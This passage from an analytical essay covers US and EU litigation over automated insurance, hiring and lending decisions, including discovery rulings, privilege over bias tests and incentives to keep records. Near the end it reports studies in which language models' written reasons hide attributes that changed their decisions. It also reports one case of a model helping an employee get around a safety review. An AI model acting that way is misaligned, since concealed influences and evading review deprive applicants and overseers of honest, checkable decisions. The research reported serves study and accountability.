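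Other companies might never hear of an arbitrator's finding. About a quarter of the clauses in Horton's collection require secrecy, and the AAA can now publish consumer awards with the names removed but doesn't have to. Every insurer that asks its staff to approve what software produces can read Judge Drozd's opinion on Cigna's doctors, but might never have seen a private award against Cigna.

Customers also have difficulty getting evidence. Since May 2025, AAA consumer arbitrators have been able to order the production of documents and questioning under oath. But an arbitrator who earns $1,500 for deciding an $850 claim on paper is unlikely to order an insurer to hand over its model and the records of 90,000 other customers. Without those records, one customer can hardly show that a formula underpays people in general. Even if she wins, the insurer can pay her the $850 and keep using the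 formula.

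## What plaintiffs can find out about a system through discovery

A federal judge can make an insurer hand over its records, which an arbitrator on a flat fee is unlikely to do. In 2026, magistrate judges in the UnitedHealth and Workday cases ruled on what the plaintiffs could see. UnitedHealth's customers will learn a lot about how its staff used nH Predict, but they won't get the code or the data behind it. The applicants suing Workday did worse, because they need to know how the software treated different groups and the rulings left them without the two best sources of that information.

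### What plaintiffs can ask for

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The court judges proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. A court that wouldn't order a search through a company's emails for one $850 claim might order it for 90,000 of them.

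In a suit over an automated decision, plaintiffs might ask for:

- the source code, which shows how the system turns information about a person into a score
- the training data, meaning the past cases from which a model learned
- design documents, which may state the system's purpose and the savings the firm expected
- validation and bias tests, which measure how often the system is wrong and for whom
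- logs of individual decisions, with the system's output and what the reviewer did next
- staff targets, evaluations and disciplinary records
- minutes of the committees that oversee the system
- testimony from the people who built it, used it or trained others to use it

A party that requests material in discovery must first show that it is relevant. An opponent who refuses to produce it must then show that it is irrelevant or too burdensome to produce.

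### UnitedHealth's attempt to split discovery

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins to divide discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the named plaintiffs' nursing care. UnitedHealth would then move for summary judgment, and the plaintiffs would get expert and class-wide discovery only if their claims survived that motion.

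On September 8, Elkins refused to split discovery. She accepted that splitting it can save money when a narrow question might end a case (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2025). But UnitedHealth proposed to litigate the whole case for eight people and then, if it lost the motion, repeat much of it for everyone else. The two sides would also argue over which documents concerned the class. They were already doing so, because UnitedHealth had left many requests unanswered, saying they were about the class.

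The refusal was especially important in a case about software, because eight patients' files can't show much of a pattern. If coverage ended on the predicted day for seven of them, UnitedHealth could offer a separate medical reason for each, but the same match across thousands of stays would be much harder to explain.

### What UnitedHealth has to produce

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had searched the files of 16 people and some shared sources, and had produced nearly 55,000 pages. The plaintiffs wanted more, and Elkins considered their requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9.

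| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Care decisions | Policies, procedures and training for nursing facilities | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Discussion of nH Predict | Documents and messages that discuss or analyse it | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of those involved | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
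| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the projected savings | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | The requested internal investigations |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | The same for naviHealth's other employees |
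| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Witnesses | Contact details for staff involved in ending coverage for 300 class members, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Contact details for the thousands of others involved |

UnitedHealth did not want to produce anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth started this work for it. Elkins extended discovery back to 2017, because a change in policies, training or incentives when the program was introduced could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She cited the Senate finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled.

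Elkins's refusal to order production of internal investigations may not extend to investigations of nH Predict. The wording refers to investigations of "other algorithms or AI tools", and UnitedHealth must still produce documents that analyse nH Predict. It should therefore have to produce any internal review of that program unless the review is privileged.

The plaintiffs lost on the issue of rehabilitation hospitals because UnitedHealth submitted a sworn declaration that it doesn't use nH Predict there, and they had no evidence to contradict it. Three Cigna customers lost their challenge to PxDx in much the same way. Plaintiffs can't easily contradict a company's sworn account of where it uses its software without the company's records, and that account can prevent them from getting those records.

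Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota later extended in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

### Why the source code stayed out

The contract claim depends on whether clinicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised. The source code would show how nH Predict arrived at 17 days, but not whether a doctor then read the patient's file or just copied the number. UnitedHealth argued that the plaintiffs could test their claim with documents about the program's inputs and use, and Elkins agreed that the code, data and rules weren't relevant. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) also connects the scope of discovery to the insurer's contractual promises.

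Preemption therefore limited the evidence as well as the claims. If the bad faith claim had survived, a judge would have had trouble calling the program's data and error rate irrelevant. UnitedHealth could now lose the case without anyone outside the company learning whether the forecasts were accurate.

I think the line is right for the remaining claim, but if the program also scheduled reviews or drafted denial letters, rather than only forecasting, its rules would bear directly on who made the decisions. The design and training documents would probably show whether it did, but the plaintiffs would have to trust those documents.

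### Whether staff followed the forecast

The most useful evidence might be a table with one row for each nursing stay, giving the forecast, the date of each review and the day coverage ended. The plaintiffs also need a comparison with decisions made without the program, because a close match between the forecast and the end of coverage could also mean that the program correctly predicted when patients would stop needing care.

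UnitedHealth says care coordinators stopped using nH Predict in reviews of advance approval in May 2023 but still use it to help schedule reviews of continuing stays. If denials of advance approval then fell while denials of continuing stays didn't, the program probably had some influence on the advance approval decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm can't determine coverage by itself. The comparison is weaker after that date because insurers may have changed several things at once in response.

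Staff records could be more direct evidence of how the forecast was used. If managers set coordinators a target for keeping stays close to the forecast and disciplined those who missed it, UnitedHealth would struggle to describe the program as a guide for families. If the forecast never appears in years of evaluations, the plaintiffs' account looks much weaker.

### Cigna's 2.1 million pages

Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, according to the parties' joint stipulation of August 2026. Both sides agreed to use software to help find the relevant documents, with the same search terms as in the Connecticut case over PxDx.

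The plaintiffs also listed 23 topics on which Cigna had to provide a witness to speak for the company, and asked to question ten named people. By late August they had questioned one company representative and held seven more depositions of Cigna witnesses. A second representative was due to testify over three days in October.

A small log may be more useful for testing the central allegation than most of those pages. If Cigna's system recorded when a doctor opened and approved each batch of claims, anyone could calculate how long the doctor spent on it. Testimony could then establish whether the doctor had looked at the patients' records elsewhere.

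### Workday's bias tests

Rejected applicants have an obvious reason to request a vendor's own bias tests. Mobley's lawyers first asked for the group data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in a May 2025 discovery order. Workday did have audit documents, which it said were privileged, and Beeler asked both sides for fuller arguments about them.

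In January 2026, a week before their class certification motion was due, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had held a list of Workday's customers since October but had not subpoenaed any of them, and had apparently left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. She cancelled the deadline but questioned whether they could adequately represent the class. Plaintiffs' lawyers with too few staff can miss evidence they are entitled to see.

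The plaintiffs renewed the request for the tests in April, but on May 29 Beeler held that the data, the testing code and the results were all privileged. Workday's in-house counsel had sworn that lawyers chose the data for the tests, that the purpose was to get legal advice, and that only people who needed the tests for that advice could see them. Workday also hadn't given the data to a regulator. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes Beeler's finding that this was "more than mere direction by its attorneys".

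The plaintiffs had argued that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). They said that data scientists had written the code and that a lawyer's involvement didn't turn engineering into legal advice. Beeler found a 2004 case, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, more relevant. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that the court in *Suboh* treated raw data as unprivileged but protected a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

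That reasoning is more convincing for the choice of data than for the results. If a test found that the software gave older applicants low grades 30% more often, anyone who saw the figure would learn something about the lawyers' concerns but much more about the software. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, Beeler herself thought the tests had some value as evidence. The ruling would do little harm if the plaintiffs could get the raw data and run their own tests.

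The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it relies on favourable results in court. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias, but it may have to produce the tests if it tells a jury that they found none.

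A lawyer's involvement doesn't always make a document privileged. Favro contrasts Beeler's ruling with one in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where a judge treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document despite the apparent involvement of lawyers. A company that tests its software as routine compliance would have a weaker claim to privilege than Workday, so companies have a reason to put lawyers in charge of testing.

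### Who controls the applicants' data

Beeler's other main ruling was that Workday didn't control the raw data. A party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and Beeler held that control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand, which Workday didn't have. Applicants' records pass through the company's software, but Workday's standard contract says the customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

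The contract does let Workday disclose customers' data when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs said a court order would meet that condition. Beeler was unpersuaded, partly because customers could go to court to prevent disclosure. The result is somewhat circular, since Workday had no right to hand over the data without an order, and the plaintiffs couldn't get an order because Workday had no right to the data.

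Meanwhile, some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together. The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn Beeler's order, and Lin had Workday respond on whether it possessed the data, a separate ground from control. On June 24 she called the order "well-reasoned" and left it in place.

Suing an independent vendor can bring many more people into one case, but the evidence is spread among the vendor's customers. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Even if the plaintiffs sought records from only the 112 employers that Workday says had enabled a challenged feature, they could face different lawyers and a different way of storing the records at each one. UnitedHealth's customers don't have this problem, because UnitedHealth owns naviHealth and the same defendants hold both the forecasts and the coverage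 decisions.

Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce filings it had made to two federal agencies, since Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. Maatman and colleagues say she found the filings relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. The filings are a poor substitute for applicants' results. The standard EEOC filing counts employees by job category, race and sex, but it doesn't record their ages or include the people the company rejected.

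### An age case without ages

Workday relied on these gaps in November 2026, when it argued that the plaintiffs' expert had neither analysed age nor given an opinion on causation. Its success before Beeler only partly explains why the ages are missing. The plaintiffs' lawyers lost months in 2025, and employers often avoid asking applicants their age, so even complete records might not include it. An expert could estimate age from graduation dates or career length, but would need the résumés. The 15,000 people who joined the case know their ages, but they are all 40 or over, and the expert also needs younger applicants to compare them with.

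Workday still has a strong argument. A plaintiff has to prove a disparity, and a good explanation for missing data isn't evidence that the software caused one. But the missing ages don't show that the software is fair. If Lin breaks up the group for lack of evidence, the public will know no more about how Workday's tools treat older people than it did when Mobley sued.

### When someone has to run the model

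A firm's documents can show what it wanted from a system, what it measured and what it told its staff. They are weaker evidence of how the system behaves, particularly if it learned from data. For example, a hiring model described in a design document as ignoring age might still use graduation dates, which can indicate age. Reading the source code may not reveal this, because much of a trained model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

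One way to test whether a fact affects the model's output is to change only that fact and run the model again. For example, an expert could make two copies of each of 1,000 résumés, one with a 1995 graduation date and one with 2015. If the software grades 300 of the 1995 versions and 360 of the 2015 versions as good or strong matches for the same jobs, the date must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the software might still react to long careers or old-fashioned job titles.

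This kind of test could avoid many of the problems in Mobley's case. The people who joined could supply their own résumés, so the expert wouldn't need employers' records or the lawyers' bias tests. Workday does control its own software, and Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information its opponent controls. The expert would still need the versions and settings in use when people applied, which Workday or its customers may not have kept. The plaintiffs would also need real hiring data to show how many applicants the effect harmed.

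Running the model would add little to the claims against UnitedHealth, because they depend on what the company's doctors did. It would also add little in a case like the one against SafeRent, where the renters could already identify the alleged flaw.

Neither Elkins nor Beeler ordered a company to run its model on test cases. Criminal courts have come closer. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, so they could challenge its reliability. But the defendant had a stronger claim to see the code than someone suing for money usually has, because prosecutors wanted to use the program's results against him.

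### Trade secrets and protective orders

In Elkins the code was excluded as irrelevant, and Beeler turned on privilege and control. Trade secrecy, the obvious objection to handing over a model, wasn't the reason for the main refusals in either case. Trade secrets have no absolute protection from discovery, and Rule 26 lets a judge order a company to reveal one under restrictions set out in a protective order.

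Restrictions on source code can be severe. A typical order lets named experts read the code on an offline computer, often at the opposing lawyers' office, and limits how much they can print. These limits protect the company from competitors but make the experts' work slower and more expensive.

Protective orders also limit what people outside the lawsuit can learn from discovery. If the plaintiffs' expert finds a serious flaw, the order will usually stop her from telling a regulator, a journalist or another customer's lawyer about it. The flaw may be made public if a party relies on the finding in an important motion, because judges need stronger reasons to seal those filings. If the company settles first, the finding may never become public.

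### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

A jury may not see every document or score that a plaintiff gets in discovery. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness and that kind of conclusion would normally need one. The judge would then apply the test for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

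Comments on proposed Rule 707 closed in February 2026. Favro wrote after Beeler's ruling in May that the judiciary was still considering rule changes on AI evidence, and expected no changes to attorney-client privilege. The Supreme Court has to send a new rule to Congress by May 1 of the year it takes effect, so Rule 707 can't be in force before December 2027.

The draft rule could make it harder for a company to use a model in court, though it wouldn't give plaintiffs access to anyone's model. If UnitedHealth offered a forecast of 17 days as proof that a patient needed no more care, it would have to show that the forecast was reliable, which would be hard to do while withholding the data behind it. The rule probably wouldn't apply if the patient offered the same forecast only to show what was on the medical director's screen.

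## Whether the threat of a lawsuit leads firms to record how decisions are made

UnitedHealth must hand over documents about nH Predict going back to 2017, while Workday has kept its bias tests private because lawyers ran them. Other companies with similar software have to decide what to write down before anyone sues them. The threat of a lawsuit gives them good reasons to record individual decisions, but weaker reasons to test a system already in use, and some reasons not to test it. California and the European Union now make it riskier to have no evidence. There is very little research on what firms actually do.

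### Why a firm would keep records

In principle, a firm that expects to be sued should keep records of its decisions, because only its own files can show a judge that a person made a decision, that somebody tested the software, or that a particular applicant was treated as the firm's rules require. With good records, the firm can win early or settle cheaply, and storing them costs little compared with a lawsuit.

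The threat of a lawsuit gives careful firms more reason to record how they make decisions than careless firms, whose records could be used against them. A log of review times would help an insurer whose doctors spend ten minutes on each claim, but it would badly hurt one whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna.

Even an honest record of human review may be weaker evidence than the firm hopes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using recommendations from a simulated AI that favored some races over others. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer whose reviewers did the same could truthfully record a human decision for every applicant. A more convincing record would include how often reviewers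 overruled the software and what they thought of each applicant before seeing its recommendation.

### Why a firm would avoid them

The argument against keeping records applies more to tests than to logs. A test may show that the software disadvantages a protected group, and plaintiffs may obtain the result in discovery. They then have evidence of a disparity they might never have been able to prove themselves, and evidence that the firm knew about it. That knowledge can increase what the firm owes, because fixed damages under the credit reporting law require a willful violation, and a willful violation of the federal age discrimination law doubles the back pay. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that when courts did force disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement.

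Suppose a vendor has sold a hiring tool for three years and expects to sell it for three more. There is a 20% chance that the tool is unlawfully biased. If it is, each three-year period adds $10 million in damages. Plaintiffs have a 10% chance of proving their case without a test result and a 40% chance with one. Leaving out the cost of testing and repairs, and assuming that the test is always right, the vendor's expected damages are:

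| Choice | Expected damages |
|---|---|
| Never test | $400,000 |
| Test now and repair; plaintiffs can get the result | $800,000 |
| Test now and repair; the result stays privileged | $200,000 |
| Test and repair before launch | $0 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but a vendor that tests its tool and repairs it really can end up worse off than one that never tests, because the repair doesn't change the decisions the tool made over the past three years. A tool that hasn't launched has no past decisions to worry about, so lawsuits should encourage testing before launch much more than later checks, even though some problems appear only once employers start using the tool.

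The argument also assumes that not having a test doesn't hurt a vendor in court. If the lack of a test raised the plaintiffs' chance to 40% as well, never testing would cost $1.6 million, and testing would be cheaper even if the plaintiffs could read all the results.

### Four ways to handle testing

| | What plaintiffs can discover | What the firm can use in its defence | What engineers can learn |
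|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | Records of actual decisions, if the firm keeps them | Nothing about tests | Only what complaints reveal |
| Ordinary business testing | The data, methods, results and emails about them | All of it | Everything |
| Testing run by lawyers | That tests took place, and raw data the firm controls, but probably not the results | Nothing, unless the firm gives up the privilege | What the lawyers pass on |
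| Published testing | The published results, and probably the work behind them | All of it | Everything, and so can customers and competitors |

The entries for testing run by lawyers follow Judge Beeler's ruling for Workday, which doesn't bind other judges.

A firm can't withhold a test from plaintiffs as privileged and also rely on it in court. It could wait to see the results and waive the privilege only if they were good, but a judge may then order it to produce other tests on the same subject. The law firm Houston Harbaugh advises companies to run separate tests for legal advice and for regulatory compliance, so that the compliance tests don't endanger the privilege over the tests run for legal advice.

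A firm can keep the privilege despite some gaps in its records. According to the plaintiffs, Workday failed to preserve its audit data from 2023 and 2024 and gave 2023 test data for its Spotlight feature to an outside auditor. Beeler didn't accept that Workday had lost the privilege for either reason.

Secrecy also makes the tests less useful. Favro recommends limiting access to lawyers and to technical experts working under their direction, which may exclude many of the engineers who maintain the model. A lawyer can tell those engineers to remove graduation dates without saying why. That may be enough for a simple repair, but an engineer who can't see which applicants the model marked down will probably struggle to find a subtler cause or avoid it in the next version. The repair is less risky than a memo explaining it, because under federal evidence rules plaintiffs generally can't use a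 later repair to prove that the earlier version was at fault.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's fair lending rule *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary compliance test out of a federal fair lending case. In return, the lender must correct any likely violation the test reveals, which may mean compensating an applicant. It loses this privilege if it uses the results as a defence. If a court later finds a violation, the applicant can use the results to argue for a remedy.

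This serves the public better than Beeler's ruling, which protects Workday's tests whether or not Workday acted on them. But the privilege covers only tests that create new information. It would probably apply if a lender ran 1,000 pairs of invented applications through its model, changing only the name within each pair. It would not cover a statistical study of the lender's loan files, although that study would show more about what happened to real customers. The privilege also doesn't apply in a suit brought only under state law.

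Lenders now have less reason to run such studies. In April 2026 the CFPB adopted a rule that drops disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal ban on discrimination in lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Treating applicants differently because of race is still illegal, and paired applications are a good way to detect it.

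### When missing records hurt the firm

Once a firm can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant files. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a remedy if the firm carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced and the loss harms the other side's case. But the judge must find that the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the firm, or deciding the case against it. A firm that never created a log, or routinely deleted it before a lawsuit was foreseeable, usually faces no consequences under the rule.

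Canada's immigration department used a program called Chinook that displayed each visa applicant's information in a spreadsheet row. Officers could choose from a list of standard reasons for refusal. Cen and colleagues report that the department deleted the spreadsheets every day and that the applicant in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) never saw them. Her lawyer questioned whether an officer who works from a single shortened row is really deciding on the application. The written reasons were kept, but reasons picked from a list are weak evidence of what the officer was thinking.

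A court can override routine deletion during a lawsuit. In 2025 the judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs even when users had deleted their chats. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, a real cost of keeping everything. (The duty to keep new chats ended that September.)

Missing records can also help plaintiffs win class certification. In *Garvey v. Gaitan*, a Nevada estate agent had collected homeowners' phone numbers from withdrawn or expired listings and left them prerecorded voicemails. Federal law required their consent, but the agent had no record that any of them had given it. Judge Gordon certified the class for that reason in March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's newsletter, *Class Action & MDL Roundup* (2026). If records had shown that some homeowners consented, the agent could have argued that the court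 had to examine each person's consent separately.

*Garvey* isn't about an automated decision, but its reasoning should apply whenever a firm's defence depends on something it did for each person, such as sending a notice. Detailed records can, however, make a class harder to certify. The same month, a California judge refused to certify a class of people whose data Meta had allegedly collected from tax-filing websites. The plaintiffs had widened the class since their complaint, and working out whose claims were still in time would have required a line-by-line review of Meta's data on each person.

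Missing records generally help the side that doesn't have to prove the point. In a discrimination case, they usually hurt the plaintiffs, as the missing ages have in Mobley's case. A firm that understands this will keep proof of notice and consent but won't rush to record how its software treats older people.

### Rules for hiring software

Some employment rules give employers a reason to keep data on unequal effects. If an employer doesn't keep this data, an agency or plaintiff may infer such effects from its absence, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The federal version of this rule, in the 1978 guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw, lets federal agencies draw the inference when the affected group is also underrepresented in the job. If the guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose one of their main federal incentives to collect the data.

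Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). That should make it harder for an employer to say it didn't keep the scores its automated system produced.

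California's AI employment regulations do not require employers to test for bias, although *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) says they do. The regulations make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence, along with the quality of the tests and what the employer did about the results. If an employer does not test, its opponent can point that out. An employer whose only tests are privileged has to disclose them to get any credit for them.

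Other states' laws give firms weaker or different incentives. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bans employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use it, but doesn't require testing. A Texas law that took effect the same month bans only intentional discrimination, so an unequal result alone doesn't violate it. The law also gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, which removes much of the legal risk of running tests. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required yearly impact assessments, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

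### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union has gone furthest in making companies pay for missing evidence. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who claims that a defective product harmed them gets help at several points:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
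2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and make the company present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the product is so complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
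5. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

An American judge must find bad intent before telling a jury to assume that lost files were unfavorable to the company that lost them, whereas the directive's presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence applies regardless of intent. A company that never tested its software has no test results to withhold, so that presumption may not affect it. But it could find it very hard to rebut a presumption based on complexity, because it would have little evidence that the software worked.

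The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. A patient whose health got worse because software ended her nursing care too early might have a claim against the software's maker. Someone in Mobley's position couldn't use the directive to claim for lost jobs, nor could a car owner claim for an $850 deduction.

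### What firms do in practice

There is almost no good evidence on whether lawsuits have changed the records that firms keep about automated decisions. The studies of deterrence that Fitzpatrick collected cover prices and what companies tell shareholders, not internal tests. Most writing on the subject is advice from law firms, and outsiders don't know how many clients follow it. Workday, a large vendor, tests its software under lawyers' control, but that doesn't show whether it would have tested more openly without the threat of lawsuits.

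New York City provides a little evidence on whether employers publish tests of their software. Since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only when the software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. But the result suggests that few employers publish tests when they can find a reason not to.

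A useful study would compare how often vendors tested their models, and who saw the results, before and after the Workday ruling of May 2026. No such study appears to exist, and the privilege would make one hard to carry out.

### What a lender's reasons can leave out

A firm that wants good records has to choose what to keep. The most basic record covers what the model received, what it returned, when, and what the reviewer did next. This shows what happened to one person and, across thousands of people, whether one group did worse than others, but it doesn't explain why.

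A feature attribution tries to explain a decision by giving each fact about a person a share of the result. Lenders have a legal reason to produce something similar, because they must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If an applicant passes the automated score and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so the lender needs a record of which stage she failed.

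Attributions can be mathematically correct and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. The method starts with an approved applicant's profile and replaces its facts with the rejected applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order. Each fact's attribution is its average effect on the score across those orders.

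In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Whichever factor is considered second is assigned all 4 points, so each factor averages 2 points across the two possible orders.

| Factor | Share of the result | Fall in risk score if only this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
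| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than addressing either listed reason, but she would have no reason to check it.

Listing the factors by their individual effect doesn't always work either. If a model penalises an applicant who has either of two problems, and she has both, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that three common tests of an explanation's accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A lender could choose the test that makes its notices look most accurate, so it should record which method it used and why.

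### Whether a model's written reasons can be trusted

Language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and a firm might save this text as a record of each decision. The text resembles a recruiter's notes, but recent experiments suggest that it often leaves out something that affected the result.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide which job candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. They used 1,336 to 2,500 applications for each task and made paired versions that differed in one attribute, such as gender. They counted the attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

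In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women with no mention of this in their output, and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. Most of these shifts were between 3 and 5 percentage points. A shift of 3 points across 100,000 applications would change about 3,000 decisions. Title VII protects men and white applicants too.

A model's written reasons can be convincing even when they omit a factor that changed its decision. In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision when a single sentence about the applicant's religion was changed. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, so someone who read only one of them would see an ordinary judgement about debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from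 minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

A language model wrote the experiment's altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. Another model judged whether the stated reasons cited that attribute, and agreed with human labels 84% of the time. To test their method, the researchers instructed one model to favour certain attributes secretly, and the method caught 85% of those biases. By December 2026 the seven models tested were no longer the most capable available, so newer ones may do better or worse.

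Asking for reasons may still reduce bias, even if the explanations remain incomplete. In a 2025 study of the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks found shifts of 6% to 12%, and found that written reasoning reduced the bias.

Other experiments had mixed results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked an answer because of how the researchers had ordered the options, then justified it without mentioning the order. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three models trained to reason at length mentioned such influences substantially more often than ordinary models did. The only influences tested were suggested answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary version on loan applications, both had the same number of hidden influences.

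A model's written reasons are much better evidence against a firm than for it. If a model writes that an applicant seems too old, a plaintiff's lawyer will show that to the jury, but reasons that never mention age are very little evidence that age played no part in the decision.

### Keeping the system so that someone can run it again

Rerunning the model with one fact changed is a more reliable way to find out what drove a decision, and an expert could do this with the résumés in Mobley's case. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this method. In one example, the language model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

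They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help another AI predict which changes would matter. None improved its predictions beyond what it could work out by reading the conversation. For a firm that wants to defend a decision, being able to repeat it is probably more useful than a stored explanation of either kind.

To allow that, the firm has to keep the application exactly as the model received it, along with the model's version, settings and instructions. Even a short instruction can affect what a model does. In another of the investigations, a model helped an employee get around a safety review because its instructions included a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

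Many firms rent their models from another company, which may update or withdraw them long before a case reaches discovery. A firm could ask for continued access in its contract, but the vendor may refuse or charge heavily for it. The firm also can't tell from rerunning the model whether a recruiter looked at the score, so it still needs its logs.

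## What finished cases cost the firms and changed in their practice

Few group lawsuits over automated decisions have ended in a payment. In four well-documented cases that did, the defendants stopped using the disputed method, at least for the people who had sued over it. But in two, its use had ended before the class action began, and in a third, a state attorney general ended it.

- SafeRent sold landlords a score that ignored tenants' housing vouchers.
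- Ingenix, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, ran databases that insurers used to decide how much to pay doctors outside their networks.
- Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS that found people guilty of fraud without anyone checking.
- Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income to claim that people had received too much in benefits.

The last two defendants were governments. They have no profits or competitors, and taxpayers cover their losses. Their cases show what a group suit can recover and how long it can take, but they are weak evidence about whether a company would change its software to avoid such a suit.

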